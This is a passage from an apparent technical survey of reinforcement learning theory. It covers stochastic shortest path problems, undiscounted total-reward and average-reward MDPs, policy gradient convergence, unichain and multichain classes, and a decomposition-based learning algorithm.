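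Under these two assumptions, the operator is no longer guaranteed to be a contraction, as in the earlier task of waiting at a cost of 1 or leaving at a cost of 5. But Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis prove that the Bellman equation still has exactly one solution, that value iteration converges to it from any start, and that policy iteration finds an optimal policy if it starts from a proper one.

The proof relies on monotonicity and on the infinite cost of never finishing. Let Tπ be the Bellman operator of a fixed policy π, which adds the expected cost of one step under π to the expected guess at the next state. Suppose some guess V satisfies V ≥ TπV in every state. Because Tπ is monotone, applying it repeatedly never raises the guess. After k applications, the result is the expected cost of the first k steps plus the expected guess at the state reached after them. The expected guess stays bounded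 because there are finitely many states, so the expected cost of the first k steps can't grow without limit as k increases. Under an improper policy, it would grow without limit from at least one state, so π is proper, and its true cost is at most V.

The Bellman equation has at most one solution. Suppose that V and W both solve it. Let π be a greedy policy for V, so that V = TπV. By the argument above, π is proper, and V must be its cost because the operator of a single proper policy contracts and has only one fixed point. Likewise, W is the cost of some proper policy σ. Since T takes the minimum over all actions, V = TV ≤ TσV. Applying Tσ repeatedly takes the right-hand side to W, so V ≤ W. Swapping V and W in the argument gives W ≤ V, so they are equal.

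Policy iteration finds the solution to the Bellman equation. It starts from a proper policy π with cost Vπ and chooses the next policy π′ to be greedy for Vπ, so Tπ′Vπ = TVπ ≤ Vπ. This inequality implies that π′ is also proper and costs no more than π from any state. Unless Vπ already solves the Bellman equation, π′ costs strictly less from some state. Since there are finitely many policies, the improvements must stop, and they can stop only at a solution. The starting policy must be proper because the evaluation equation for an improper policy has no finite solution. For example, a policy that always waits, at a cost of 1 per step, gives V = 1 + V, which no finite V satisfies.

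To show that value iteration converges, let V∗ be the solution of the Bellman equation and π∗ an optimal proper policy. If the initial guess is above V∗, the sweeps never fall below V∗ or exceed the values from applying Tπ∗ repeatedly. Those values converge to V∗, so the sweeps do too. For low guesses, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis start from V∗ minus a constant. A sweep can't lower this guess, so the values rise, and their limit solves the Bellman equation and must be V∗. Any other guess lies between a high guess and a low guess of these kinds, so by monotonicity its sweeps also converge to V∗.

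Bertsekas and Yu show that convergence from above is geometric, because the optimal proper policy's operator is a contraction. Convergence from below is not guaranteed to be geometric. In the waiting task, an agent that underestimates the task's cost has to learn the cost of waiting one step at a time.

For this reason Hansen suggests starting value iteration from the cost of a proper policy. Every greedy policy found during the iteration is then also proper, and if all costs are positive, error bounds are easy to compute. If each step costs at least c, a policy with a total cost of V(s) takes at most V(s)/c steps on average. So if every step costs at least 1, the current value is 50 and the next sweep would change no value by more than 0.01, the current value is at most 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 too high.

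### Loops that cost nothing

The assumption about infinite cost fails as soon as an agent can circle for free. Take one state where staying costs 0 and ending costs b. The operator is

TV = min(V, b),

and every number up to b solves the Bellman equation. Bertsekas and Yu use this task, with a cost of a for staying, to show how much depends on a. With specific numbers, the possibilities are:

| Cost of staying | Cost of ending | Lowest total cost | Solutions of the Bellman equation |
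|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0, by staying for ever | every number up to 2 |
| 0 | −2 | −2, by ending | every number up to −2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2, by ending | only 2 |
| −0.1 | 2 | minus infinity, by staying for ever | none |

In the top row, value iteration from any guess above 2 stops at 2, although the lowest cost is 0. From a guess of 1, it stays at 1. Policy iteration may stop at the policy that ends the task, since ending and staying look equally good once the state's value is 2. In the second row, where ending gives a reward of 2, policy iteration may alternate between the two policies forever. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis note that this difficulty affects stopping problems in which all costs and rewards are zero until the agent stops.

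Any positive cost of staying restores uniqueness. If staying costs 0.1, for example, V = 0.1 + V has no solution, so V must equal the cost of ending. A tiny staying cost can make value iteration slow, though. If staying costs 0.001 and ending costs 2, value iteration from zero needs 2,000 sweeps. Francis-Staite remarks that zero-cost loops may be unrealistic, because actions usually take at least a little time.

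Bertsekas and Yu turn this repair into a general method. They assume that a proper policy exists and that the lowest cost V∗ is finite, but they allow improper policies with finite cost. They then add a small amount δ to the cost of every step. This gives every improper policy infinite cost from some state, so the earlier theory applies. A proper policy's cost rises only by δ times its expected number of steps. As δ shrinks to zero, the optimal cost of the modified problem approaches V̂, the lowest cost among proper policies.

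Bertsekas and Yu prove that V̂ is the only solution of the Bellman equation among functions that are at least V̂ everywhere, and that value iteration converges to V̂ from any of these functions. A version of policy iteration that adds a smaller δ in each round also converges to V̂. These methods may not find V∗, the lowest cost over all policies. If costs can be positive or negative and transitions are random, V∗ may not even solve the Bellman equation. If no cost is negative, Bertsekas and Yu recover V∗ by transforming the problem into one that meets the earlier assumptions.

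In the top row of the table, V̂ is 2 and V∗ is 0. A designer who wants the task finished presumably wants V̂, since the policy behind V∗ never finishes. But δ must be small enough not to change which proper policy is best. If one route costs 5 and takes 10 steps, and another costs 4 and takes 100, any δ above about 0.011 makes the 10-step route appear to have the lower cost.

Bertsekas (2017), in *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, studies tasks with infinitely many states and nonnegative costs. If the cost per step is bounded, and some policy finishes within a bounded expected time from every state where finishing is possible, then V∗ is the smallest bounded solution of Bellman's equation and V̂ is the largest. Value iteration converges to V̂ from any bounded guess above it. Starting from zero, it converges to V∗ if each state has finitely many actions.

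Even when every policy finishes quickly, the Bellman equation can have more than one solution if unbounded value functions are allowed. In a simplified version of an example from the same paper, the state is a number x that doubles with probability 1/2 at each step, and otherwise the task ends. Every step has zero cost, so the true cost is 0 from every state. But V(x) = |x| also solves the Bellman equation, because half of |2x| is |x|. The chance that the task is still running halves with each step, but |x| doubles, so the expected value of V doesn't shrink. A discount factor of 1/2 would have the same effect as this chance of stopping, so discounting doesn't guarantee a unique solution either when value functions can be unbounded.

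### Learning from experience

Q-learning carries over to SSPs most easily when every policy is proper, because each noisy update then moves an estimate toward the output of a contraction, as in the discounted case, except that the errors are weighted. Tsitsiklis's 1994 paper also covered tasks with improper policies, using monotonicity in place of contraction, but his proof assumed that the estimates stay bounded. That assumption needed its own proof because a non-expansive operator need not shrink large errors, so random noise might in principle push the estimates out without limit. Yu and Bertsekas proved in *On Boundedness of Q-Learning Iterates for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* that the estimates stay bounded with probability 1.

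Improper policies cause a more practical problem for methods that learn from whole runs. In the Monte Carlo exploring starts method, the agent begins in a randomly chosen state, follows its current greedy policy to the end and uses the total cost to update its estimates. Liu (2020) proves in *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning with Monte Carlo Exploring Starts* that a version of this method converges without discounting if every policy is proper. If some policies are improper, the greedy policy may be one of them, and the run may never end. Liu's remedy is to let the process stop with a small probability at every step, which in effect restores discounting with γ slightly below 1.

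Natural policy gradient is also widely studied, and its practical variants, such as proximal policy optimization, are the most common methods in large-scale applications. Natural policy gradient keeps a score for each action in each state. In every round it adds a multiple of the current policy's action values to the scores, and the next policy picks actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their scores. *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration* (Nanda and Chen, 2026) shows that this is equivalent to policy iteration that averages the action values of all past policies and softens the greedy choice. Nanda and Chen can therefore use the Bellman operator's contraction to analyse a method that others had mostly treated as gradient ascent.

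For SSPs in which every policy is proper, the method provably converges geometrically without a discount factor. With multiples that roughly double each round, the error bound shrinks by a factor of (1 + κ)/2 per round, where κ is the contraction factor for action values. An earlier analysis achieved a geometric rate only with multiples that depend on the optimal policy, which the algorithm is supposed to find. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1−κ), the longest expected delay. This delay takes the place of the effective horizon.

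Nanda and Chen also show that the policies still improve from round to round when some policies are improper, as long as the first policy is proper and every improper policy has infinite cost from some state and action. They don't prove a rate of convergence for that case, because without a contraction there is no factor κ to determine the rate.

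## When can future rewards simply be added up?

An undiscounted sum of rewards can be finite even when a task has no terminal state. For example, a household robot that has finished its chores may roam the house forever without earning or losing any more reward, so its total stops changing.

### Gains and losses

Adding rewards in the order they arrive doesn't always give an answer. If they alternate between +1 and −1 for ever, the running total alternates between 1 and 0. Theorists therefore add gains and losses separately. For a policy π and a starting state s, let

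V₊(s) = the expected sum of max(r, 0) over all steps,
V₋(s) = the expected sum of max(−r, 0) over all steps.

The expected sum of positive rewards, V₊(s), and the expected sum of the sizes of negative rewards, V₋(s), can't fall as the agent takes more steps, so each has a limit, which may be infinite. The total is Vπ(s) = V₊(s) − V₋(s). If only one of the two sums is infinite, the total is plus or minus infinity. If both are infinite, the total is undefined because it would be ∞ − ∞.

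Yu (2014), in *On Convergence of Value Iteration for a Class of Total Cost Markov Decision Processes*, requires the expected sum of positive rewards to be finite under every policy and from every state. The expected total reward can then be minus infinity, but it is never undefined. This condition excludes some tasks whose running totals still have a limit. For example, in a loop that alternates rewards of 1 and −3, the running total goes to minus infinity, but the positive rewards alone sum to infinity. The theory of stochastic shortest paths can handle some tasks of this kind.

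*Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) assumes that both sums are finite under every policy. This holds when language models are trained without discounting and get a single reward at the end of each episode. *Convergent Dynamic Programming* (Hordijk, 1975) uses the same assumption to prove that an optimal stationary policy exists if there are finitely many states and actions.

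When every policy's total reward is finite, every policy averages zero reward per step in the long run, so the average can't distinguish a policy that earns 5 in total from one that earns 500. Yu and Heidt (2026) note in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* that maximizing the total is generally more demanding than maximizing the average.

### Only gains or only losses

The theory is simplest when all rewards have the same sign. In 1967 David Blackwell studied the positive model, in which no reward is below zero. Strauch (1966), in *Negative dynamic programming*, studied the negative model, in which no reward is above zero. (Papers that minimize costs often swap the two names.)

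A four-state MDP from Lee and Ryu contains a small example of each. In state s₁ the agent can stay, with reward 0, or move to s₃, with reward −1. In s₂ it can stay, with reward 0, or move to s₄, with reward +1. States s₃ and s₄ lead only to themselves and pay nothing. The best total is 0 from s₁, by staying, and 1 from s₂, by moving. Staying is free, so the Bellman equation has many solutions, as it does for zero-cost loops in SSPs. If s₃ and s₄ have value 0, every number from −1 up solves it at s₁, and every number from 1 up solves it at s₂. The sign of the rewards determines which solution is the true value V∗:

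| | Positive model | Negative model |
|---|---|---|
| True value | smallest nonnegative solution | largest nonpositive solution |
| Value iteration from zero | converges to V∗ | converges to V∗ if each state has finitely many actions |
| Policy that is greedy for V∗ | may not be optimal | optimal |
| Policy whose own value solves the Bellman equation | optimal | may not be optimal |

After n sweeps from zero, value iteration gives the best total reward over n steps. In the positive model, these totals never fall as n grows, and they converge to V∗. Because the operator is monotone, value iteration also converges to V∗ from any starting guess between 0 and V∗. It may not do so from a guess above V∗. For example, a guess of 5 at s₂ stays at 5.

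Deciding when to stop value iteration is harder without discounting. Suppose a state has a 0.001 probability of giving a reward of 1 and moving to s₄, and otherwise repeats with no reward. Its true value is 1, but if value iteration starts from zero, no sweep changes the estimate by more than 0.001, even when the estimate is far from 1. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) lists several variants of value iteration, such as interval iteration, that address accuracy and convergence problems.

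In the negative model, the best n-step totals start at zero and never rise, but with infinitely many actions their limit can be above the true value. Suppose the agent picks any whole number n, waits n steps and then loses 1. Every choice loses 1, so the true value of the first state is −1. But after any finite number of sweeps, some choices of n still put the loss beyond the steps counted, so the computed value is still 0. Infinitely many sweeps would bring every waiting state down to −1, and one more sweep would then correct the first state. Maitra and Sudderth (1990), in *The Optimal Reward Operator in Negative Dynamic Programming*, prove that continuing past infinity in this way always eventually reaches V∗. Yu and Bertsekas (2013), in *A Mixed Value and Policy Iteration Method for Stochastic Control with Universally Measurable Policies*, show that ordinary value iteration converges to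 V∗ from any starting guess between V∗ and a fixed multiple of it, such as 2V∗.

### Why the greedy test depends on the sign

If a policy is greedy for V∗, then for every number of steps n

V∗(s) = E[total of the first n rewards] + E[V∗(sₙ)],

where sₙ is the state after n steps. In the negative model the last term is never above zero, so the policy's rewards add up to at least V∗ and the policy is optimal. In the positive model the last term can stay above zero for ever, which means that the agent keeps putting off a reward it never collects.

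Ross (1972), in *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models*, gives an example due to Strauch. In state i, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the agent can accept a final reward of 1 − 1/i or move to state i + 1 with a reward of 0. By waiting long enough before accepting, it can get as close to 1 as it likes, so V∗ is 1 in every state. The policy that is greedy with respect to V∗ always moves on, so it never accepts a final reward and its total reward is 0.

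In the positive model, by contrast, a policy is optimal exactly when its own value function solves the Bellman equation. Ross gives a short proof. If π's value function solves the equation, then following another policy for n steps and switching to π earns no more than following π from the start. Rewards after the switch are never negative, so π earns at least as much as any other policy earns in n steps, for every n.

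Ross applies the test to a gambler who bets whole units at even money, wins each bet with probability p, and tries to reach a target fortune before going broke. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1, so the expected total reward is the probability of success. If p is at least 1/2, always betting one unit passes the test. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage had used a similar argument for p of at most 1/2, where the best strategy is to bet everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Starting from 2 units with a target of 4, betting one unit at a time succeeds 69% of the time at p = 0.6, compared with 60% for betting everything. At p = 0.4, the figures are 31% and 40%.

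In the negative model, a suboptimal policy can pass this test. A policy that always moves has value −1 at s₁, which solves the Bellman equation, although staying is better.

### Gains and losses together

With rewards of both signs, value iteration from zero can fail even in a finite MDP, as Yu points out. Suppose an agent can either wait, for a reward of 0, or take a loan that pays 2 now and costs 3 on the next step. It should never borrow, so the true value is 0. But the best n-step plan is to borrow on the last step, because the repayment then comes after the plan ends. Value iteration therefore gives 2 after the first sweep and stays there.

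A better starting guess comes from a theorem of Jan van der Wal, which Yu extends. The guess is the solution to the problem with all gains set to zero, which makes it a negative model. Value iteration then runs from that guess with the gains restored. In the loan example, the guess is 0 before borrowing and −3 when the repayment is due, and both values are already correct.

### Two pathologies

Strauch's example has infinitely many states and no optimal policy. Lee and Ryu use their four-state MDP to show that greedy choices can fail even when an optimal policy exists. At s₂, moving has Q∗ = 1. Staying also has Q∗ = 0 + V∗(s₂) = 1, because the agent could still move later. A policy that always stays is therefore greedy for Q∗, but it earns 0. Discounting would break the tie, because staying would be worth only γ.

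Hordijk shows that a policy is optimal if and only if it is greedy for V∗ and the expected value of V∗(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows. Always staying at s₂ fails the second condition, since V∗(sₙ) is 1 at every step. Lee and Ryu conclude that value iteration and Q-learning may not produce an optimal policy even when they approximate Q∗ well. In this MDP, choosing at random between the tied actions would be optimal, because the agent would eventually move.

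The other pathology is a jump in a policy's value. An agent that always stays at s₁ has a total of 0. If it moves with probability ε at each step, it is certain to move eventually, so its total is −1 for any ε > 0. With discounting, the value changes smoothly with ε. At γ = 0.99, it is about −0.09 for ε = 0.001 and −0.01 for ε = 0.0001. The jump is a problem for policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by changing its action probabilities in small steps and rely on those steps having small effects.

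### Keeping every action possible

Lee and Ryu avoid the jump by considering only policies that give every action a positive probability. Neural networks with a softmax output layer, which turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, always produce such policies.

These policies allow the same transitions and differ only in how likely each transition is. They therefore split the states in the same way into recurrent states, which the agent is certain to return to, and transient states, which it may never return to. In the four-state MDP, s₃ and s₄ are recurrent, and s₁ and s₂ are transient. A policy that always stays at s₁ makes s₁ recurrent, and the value jumps at that policy.

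An agent that reaches a recurrent state visits it infinitely often. If the expected reward there were not zero, the agent's total gains or total losses would be infinite. So if both are finite, the expected reward must be zero in every recurrent state, and only transient states contribute to the total reward.

Let Pπ be the matrix of transition probabilities under π, and let Uπ be the same matrix with every entry set to zero except those between two transient states. The spectral radius of Pπ is 1. That of Uπ is below 1, because the agent eventually leaves the transient states for good. If rπ lists the expected one-step rewards and I is the identity matrix, then

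Vπ = rπ + Uπrπ + Uπ²rπ + … = (I − Uπ)⁻¹rπ.

If the policy moves from s₁ with probability ε > 0, the entry of Uπ for s₁ is 1 − ε and the expected reward is −ε, so the value is −ε/ε = −1. At ε = 0 the state becomes recurrent, its entry drops from nearly 1 to 0, and the formula gives 0. This drop does not occur among policies that keep every action possible, so the value changes continuously among them.

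### The policy gradient without discounting

The standard policy gradient theorem weights each state by its discounted share of the agent's visits. That share has no direct counterpart at γ = 1, because the agent visits recurrent states infinitely often. Lee and Ryu replace it with the transient visitation measure

δπ(s) = the entry for s in μ(I − Uπ)⁻¹,

where μ is a row of starting probabilities. For a transient state, this is the expected number of visits. It is always finite, but it isn't a probability and can be well above 1. An agent that starts at s₁ and moves with probability 0.01 spends 100 steps there on average.

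If all totals are finite and the policy gives every action a positive probability, the gradient of the expected total with respect to the policy's parameters is

∇Vπ = Σₛ δπ(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) Qπ(s, a).

So making a good action more likely helps in proportion to how often the agent visits the state. Richard Sutton and colleagues had proved the theorem only for discounted and average rewards.

Even with the repair, a policy gradient method never learns to stay at s₁. Under every policy that keeps both actions possible, staying and moving at s₁ both have Qπ = −1, because an agent that stays now will move later. The formula therefore gives a gradient of zero at s₁.

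### Which methods converge

Lee and Ryu prove that their policy gradient methods converge to the best value that can be approached by policies giving every action a positive probability. If no reward is negative, this value equals the true optimum. Otherwise it may be lower, as at s₁, where it is −1 instead of 0. When they ran their methods on the four-state MDP, the error never reached zero. Policy gradient methods thus succeed at s₂ but fail at s₁. A greedy policy for Q∗ is right at s₁ but may fail at s₂.

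The proofs assume finite totals and a starting distribution that gives every state a positive probability. One of the two methods they cover, projected policy gradient, changes the action probabilities directly, then moves to the nearest policy that gives every action a probability of at least α. With a small enough step size, its error after k rounds is at most a constant divided by k, measured against the best policy that meets this minimum. The constant grows with the numbers of states and actions, and roughly with the cube of C, the longest expected time that any allowed policy spends in transient states. In the four-state MDP, C is 1/α. Lowering α can bring the limit closer to the optimum but weakens the guarantee on speed.

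Natural policy gradient with softmax probabilities needs no minimum. With a constant step size, its error also shrinks at least as fast as 1/k, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. With growing step sizes, the error bound shrinks geometrically, because it is multiplied by 1 − 1/ϑ each round. ϑ is the largest ratio, over all states, between a good policy's expected visits to a state and the probability of starting there. If ϑ = 10, the bound falls by 10% each round if the step size grows by at least 11%. The designer has to know ϑ to choose these step sizes. This geometric rate doesn't require a terminal state, whereas Nanda and Chen's required every policy to be proper.

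Lee and Ryu also analyse natural policy gradient when the agent must estimate action values using a simulator that can start in any state. The number of samples needed to reach an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε² with increasing step sizes and as 1/ε⁵ with a constant step size. Both numbers also grow with the cube of the transient half-life, which is the number of steps after which the agent has at most a 50% chance of still being in a transient state.

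In experiments on two small grid worlds, where the only reward was 1 for reaching a goal, natural policy gradient with growing step sizes converged fastest. Projected policy gradient levelled off below the optimum, but came closer to it with smaller α. All these results are for policies that store a separate set of probabilities for each state. Lee and Ryu leave policies that can't represent every choice, and the ordinary softmax policy gradient, to future work.

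## What does an average-reward objective assume about the environment?

In a task that never ends, a designer can maximize the average reward per step instead of discounting. The difficulty depends mainly on whether the agent can get back to states it has left. If it always can, the best average is the same wherever it starts, and one equation per state determines it. If it can't, the best average may depend on the starting state, and determining it requires a second set of equations.

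### Gain and bias

The gain of a stationary policy π from state s is its long-run average reward:

gπ(s) = lim (1/n) E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁] as n → ∞.

In a finite MDP this limit always exists, even if the policy makes the agent repeat a fixed cycle. The agent eventually enters a recurrent class and stays there. The gain from s is therefore an average of the recurrent classes' average rewards, weighted by the agent's probability of ending up in each, as *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out.

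Suppose a machine is either working or broken. Running it for a step gives a reward of 1 and breaks it with probability 0.1. Repairing it takes one step and gives a reward of −4. On average the machine runs for ten steps and then needs one step of repair, so the total reward is 10 − 4 = 6 every 11 steps. Its gain is 6/11, or about 0.55 per step, whether it starts out working or broken.

The gain ignores anything that happens only for a limited time. A policy that loses a million in its first year and then earns 1 per step has the same gain as one that earns 1 per step from the start. The bias measures this difference. It is the expected total by which the rewards exceed the gain:

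hπ(s) = E[(r₀ − gπ(s₀)) + (r₁ − gπ(s₁)) + …], with s₀ = s.

If the running total keeps oscillating, theorists use its long-run average. The machine's bias is about 0.41 when it starts out working and −4.13 when it starts out broken. The difference, 4.55, is the total reward lost by starting with a broken machine: 4 for the repair, plus the 0.55 an average step would have earned.

A policy is gain-optimal if no policy has a higher gain from any state. It is bias-optimal if it also has the highest bias among the gain-optimal policies.

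### The optimality equation

Suppose that the best gain g is the same from every state. For large n, the best total reward over n steps should then be roughly ng + h(s), where h(s) reflects how good a starting point s is. One undiscounted sweep of value iteration turns the best n-step totals into the best totals for n + 1 steps, so

(n + 1)g + h(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) (ng + h(s′)) ].

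Subtracting ng from both sides gives the average-reward optimality equation:

g + h(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ].

This derivation is only approximate, but any solution gives the best gain. If g and h solve the equation, then under any policy the expected reward at step t is at most g + E[h(sₜ)] − E[h(sₜ₊₁)]. Over n steps the middle h terms cancel, so the expected total reward is at most ng + h(s₀) − E[h(sₙ)]. After dividing by n, the h terms vanish as n grows, so no policy has a gain above g. Under a policy that is greedy for h, each inequality becomes an equality, so its gain is exactly g.

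The equation therefore determines g, but it never determines h completely, because adding a constant to h in every state adds the same constant to both sides. For a single state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, the undiscounted Bellman equation V = 1 + V has no solution. The average-reward equation is g + h = 1 + h, so g = 1 and h can be any number. *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) notes that in some environments two solutions can differ by more than a constant.

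### Five classes of environment

The machine belongs to the most restrictive class, in which every policy keeps visiting every state. Suppose it also has a fast setting that earns 2 per step but breaks it half the time. The machine will keep breaking and being repaired at either setting. Each policy's gain is therefore the same from either starting state, 0.55 at the normal speed and 0 at the fast one.

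A unichain MDP also allows transient states, as long as each policy has only one recurrent class. Adding a third state, in which the agent unpacks the new machine, makes the example unichain. The agent passes through this state once and never returns, so it doesn't affect the gain.

In both classes, h is unique up to a constant. Suppose that h and h′ both solve the equation, and let u = h′ − h. Under a policy π that is greedy for h, the expected value of u never rises from one step to the next, so u equals its minimum throughout π's recurrent class. Under a policy π′ that is greedy for h′, the expected value of u never falls, so u equals its maximum throughout the recurrent class of π′. The two recurrent classes must share a state, because otherwise a policy that followed π in one and π′ in the other would have two recurrent classes. The minimum and maximum of u are therefore equal, so u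 is constant.

In a communicating MDP, the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. Suppose an MDP has two rooms, A and B. Staying in A gives a reward of 1 per step, staying in B gives 2, and moving between them gives 0. A policy that always stays put has two recurrent classes, one for each room, so the MDP isn't unichain. That policy's gain depends on where the agent starts, but the best gain is 2 from both rooms, because an agent in A can move to B.

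If staying pays 2 in both rooms, h is no longer unique up to a constant. The equation for room A is

2 + h(A) = max[ 2 + h(A), h(B) ],

which holds whenever h(B) is at most h(A) + 2. The equation for B is the same with the rooms swapped, so any difference between −2 and 2 will do.

Neither of these classes contains the other. The rooms are communicating but not unichain, while the machine with its unpacking state is unichain but not communicating. According to *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012), an MDP in which every action has only one possible outcome is unichain exactly when any two cycles share a state. The paper argues that this makes the unichain condition very strict. Joining two separate unichain MDPs with an action leading each way generally produces an MDP that is not unichain.

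Weakly communicating MDPs include all of the classes above. Each has one set of states that the agent can never leave and in which it can get from any state to any other, plus any states that are transient under every policy. An example is the two rooms with an entrance hall that the agent leaves at once and can't re-enter. The best gain is still the same from every state, so one equation per state is enough.

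General multichain MDPs lack even this guarantee. Suppose a robot collects 1 sample per step on a hilltop. It can also climb down, which takes one step and earns nothing. With probability 0.8 it reaches a valley with 3 samples per step, and with probability 0.2 it falls into a barren ravine. It can't leave either place. The best gain is 3 in the valley, 0 in the ravine and 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on the hilltop, so no single g can solve the optimality equation.

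| Class | Example | Gain of a given policy | Best gain | Equations per state | Is h unique up to a constant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every policy recurrent | the machine | same from every state | same from every state | one | yes |
| Unichain | the machine with unpacking | same from every state | same from every state | one | yes |
| Communicating | two rooms | may depend on the start | same from every state | one | not always |
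| Weakly communicating | two rooms and a hall | may depend on the start | same from every state | one | not always |
| General multichain | the hill | may depend on the start | may depend on the start | two | not always |

### Permanent mistakes and sudden jumps

In a weakly communicating MDP, the agent can recover from any mistake. If it stays in room A for a thousand steps before trying room B, it loses about a thousand in total reward, but its gain is still 2. On the hill, one action can permanently determine the gain. Yu and Heidt argue that real environments are often like this, since a robot may damage its own parts or go down a slope too steep to climb back up.

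Irreversibility also limits what an agent can learn. A robot that lands in the ravine never learns what rewards the valley gives, and one that stays on the hilltop never learns the rewards in either place. Yu and Heidt allow for several runs or a simulator because a single run may miss important parts of the environment.

Like the total reward, the gain can jump when the policy changes slightly. A robot that always stays on the hilltop has a gain of 1. If it climbs down with probability 0.000001 at each step, it stays for about a million steps on average, but its gain is 2.4. With γ = 0.99, the same change raises the value of the hilltop only from 100 to about 100.01. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, warn that such jumps can make gradient-based methods inefficient.

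The gain can also jump in a communicating MDP. In the first version of the two rooms, if the agent always stays in B once it gets there, the gain from A jumps from 1 to 2 as soon as the agent has any chance of moving to B. In a unichain MDP the gain changes continuously, because each policy has one recurrent class and the share of time the agent spends in each state varies smoothly with the action probabilities.

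### Which conditions can a designer check?

The unichain condition applies to every policy, and an MDP with 30 states and three actions in each has about 200 trillion deterministic policies. Tsitsiklis (2007), in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs*, showed that checking the condition is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it for all MDPs in polynomial time.

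The proof turns 3SAT, a problem known to be hard, into an MDP. In 3SAT, each clause lists three conditions, such as "x is true" or "y is false", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables meets at least one condition in every clause. The MDP has two hubs, a and b, and the agent passes through one of them every third step. Each variable has a "true" state and a "false" state, and the policy decides which hub each one leads to.

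A policy has two recurrent classes only if the routes from a never meet the routes from b. Either hub can send the agent to choose between any variable's two states, so the routes from a must use one state and the routes from b the other. The states used by the routes from a give a truth assignment. Hub a can also send the agent to any clause, where the policy must pick a state that meets one of the clause's conditions. That state must also be in the assignment, so the assignment satisfies the clause. The MDP therefore has a policy with two recurrent classes exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution.

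Efficient algorithms can check whether an MDP is unichain in some special cases, such as when every action has a deterministic outcome. *On polynomial cases of the unichain classification problem for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives others for MDPs with a state that is recurrent under every deterministic policy, or a state where some action keeps the agent forever.

Checking whether an MDP is weakly communicating is much easier, because it depends only on which states can lead to which others. Standard graph algorithms can work this out in polynomial time. Tsitsiklis argues that weak communication is also the more natural condition. When an MDP satisfies it, the best gain is the same from every state for any rewards. Otherwise, the best gain depends on the starting state for a whole range of rewards, not just a few exceptional values. It might still be the same everywhere for the rewards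 at hand, but in general the only way to find out is to solve the problem.

The unichain condition still matters when the designer adds constraints, such as a limit on average fuel use. With these constraints, a unichain MDP has an optimal stationary policy, though that policy may have to choose actions at random. Without the condition, for some rewards and constraints, every optimal policy has to change over time.

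### Two equations for the general case

In a general multichain MDP, g depends on the state, and each state has two equations:

g(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) g(s′),

g(s) + h(s) = max over a in A∗(s) of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ].

A∗(s) is the set of actions that attain the maximum in the first equation. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (2025) explains why the general case needs both equations. The first deals with steering towards the best recurrent class, and the second with earning as much as possible once there. If g is the same in every state, the first equation holds for every action, which leaves the single equation from before.

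The first equation requires only that the hilltop's gain be at least 2.4, because staying there leaves g unchanged. The second equation rules out higher values. If g were 3 on the hilltop, for example, only staying would attain the maximum in the first equation, and the second would become 3 + h = 1 + h, which is impossible. With g = 2.4, climbing down also attains the maximum, and both equations hold with h = −2.4 on the hilltop and 0 in the valley and the ravine.

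Letting the maximum in the second equation range over all actions makes the equation simpler but can give the wrong gain. On the hill, g = 3 and h = −3 at the top would then satisfy both equations. Staying attains the maximum in the first equation and climbing down attains it in the second, but no policy can do both. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* includes a proof that a solution of the simplified pair also solves the original pair exactly when a single policy attains both maxima in every state.

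### Bather's decomposition

John Bather found a way to split any finite MDP into communicating parts. His method uses only the transition graph, which shows the states each action can lead to but not their probabilities.

The procedure starts with level 0, which contains every set of states that the agent can move around in freely but can't leave under any policy. It then sets aside the states from which the agent is sure to reach level 0 under every policy. From each remaining state, some policy can avoid level 0. The procedure removes every action that might lead out of these remaining states and repeats these steps on them to find level 1, continuing until no states are left.

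In the hill example, the valley and the ravine are separate level-0 classes. The robot can stay on the hilltop indefinitely, so the hilltop isn't sure to lead to either. Once the procedure removes the climbing-down action, the hilltop becomes a level-1 class, with that action as its exit.

Every recurrent class of every stationary policy lies inside exactly one of the classes that the procedure finds, and each of those classes is recurrent under some policy. So the decomposition identifies all the regions of the state space where an agent could remain in the long run. The next step is to work out the average reward available in each class and whether the agent should stay there or leave.

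### Learning with Yu and Heidt's algorithm

In October 2026, Yu and Heidt turned this idea into a learning algorithm for general multichain MDPs. The algorithm needs the transition graph in advance, meaning it must know which transitions are possible, but it learns about rewards and probabilities from experience. A simulator's code often shows which transitions are possible even when their probabilities are hard to calculate.

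The first phase applies Bather's decomposition. The second runs a separate learner in each class, using only actions that can't lead out of it. Each learner uses RVI Q-learning, a form of Q-learning for average rewards, to estimate the best gain available to an agent that stays in the class.

In the third phase, the algorithm learns whether to stay in a class or leave it. It shrinks each class to a single state, where the agent can either stop and receive the class's estimated gain as a one-off reward, or take an exit for a reward of 0. Every exit has some chance of leading to a lower level, and at level 0 the agent can only stop, so every policy in this smaller problem eventually stops. This makes every policy proper in the stochastic shortest path sense, so ordinary Q-learning converges without a discount factor. On the hill, stopping at the top is worth 1 and climbing down is worth 2.4,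 so the algorithm learns to climb down.

The fourth phase turns these decisions into a policy for the original MDP. It uses the policy learned in the second phase for each class where the decision is to stay, and directs the agent to the chosen exit where the decision is to leave. The last three phases run at the same time, each using the latest estimates from the others.

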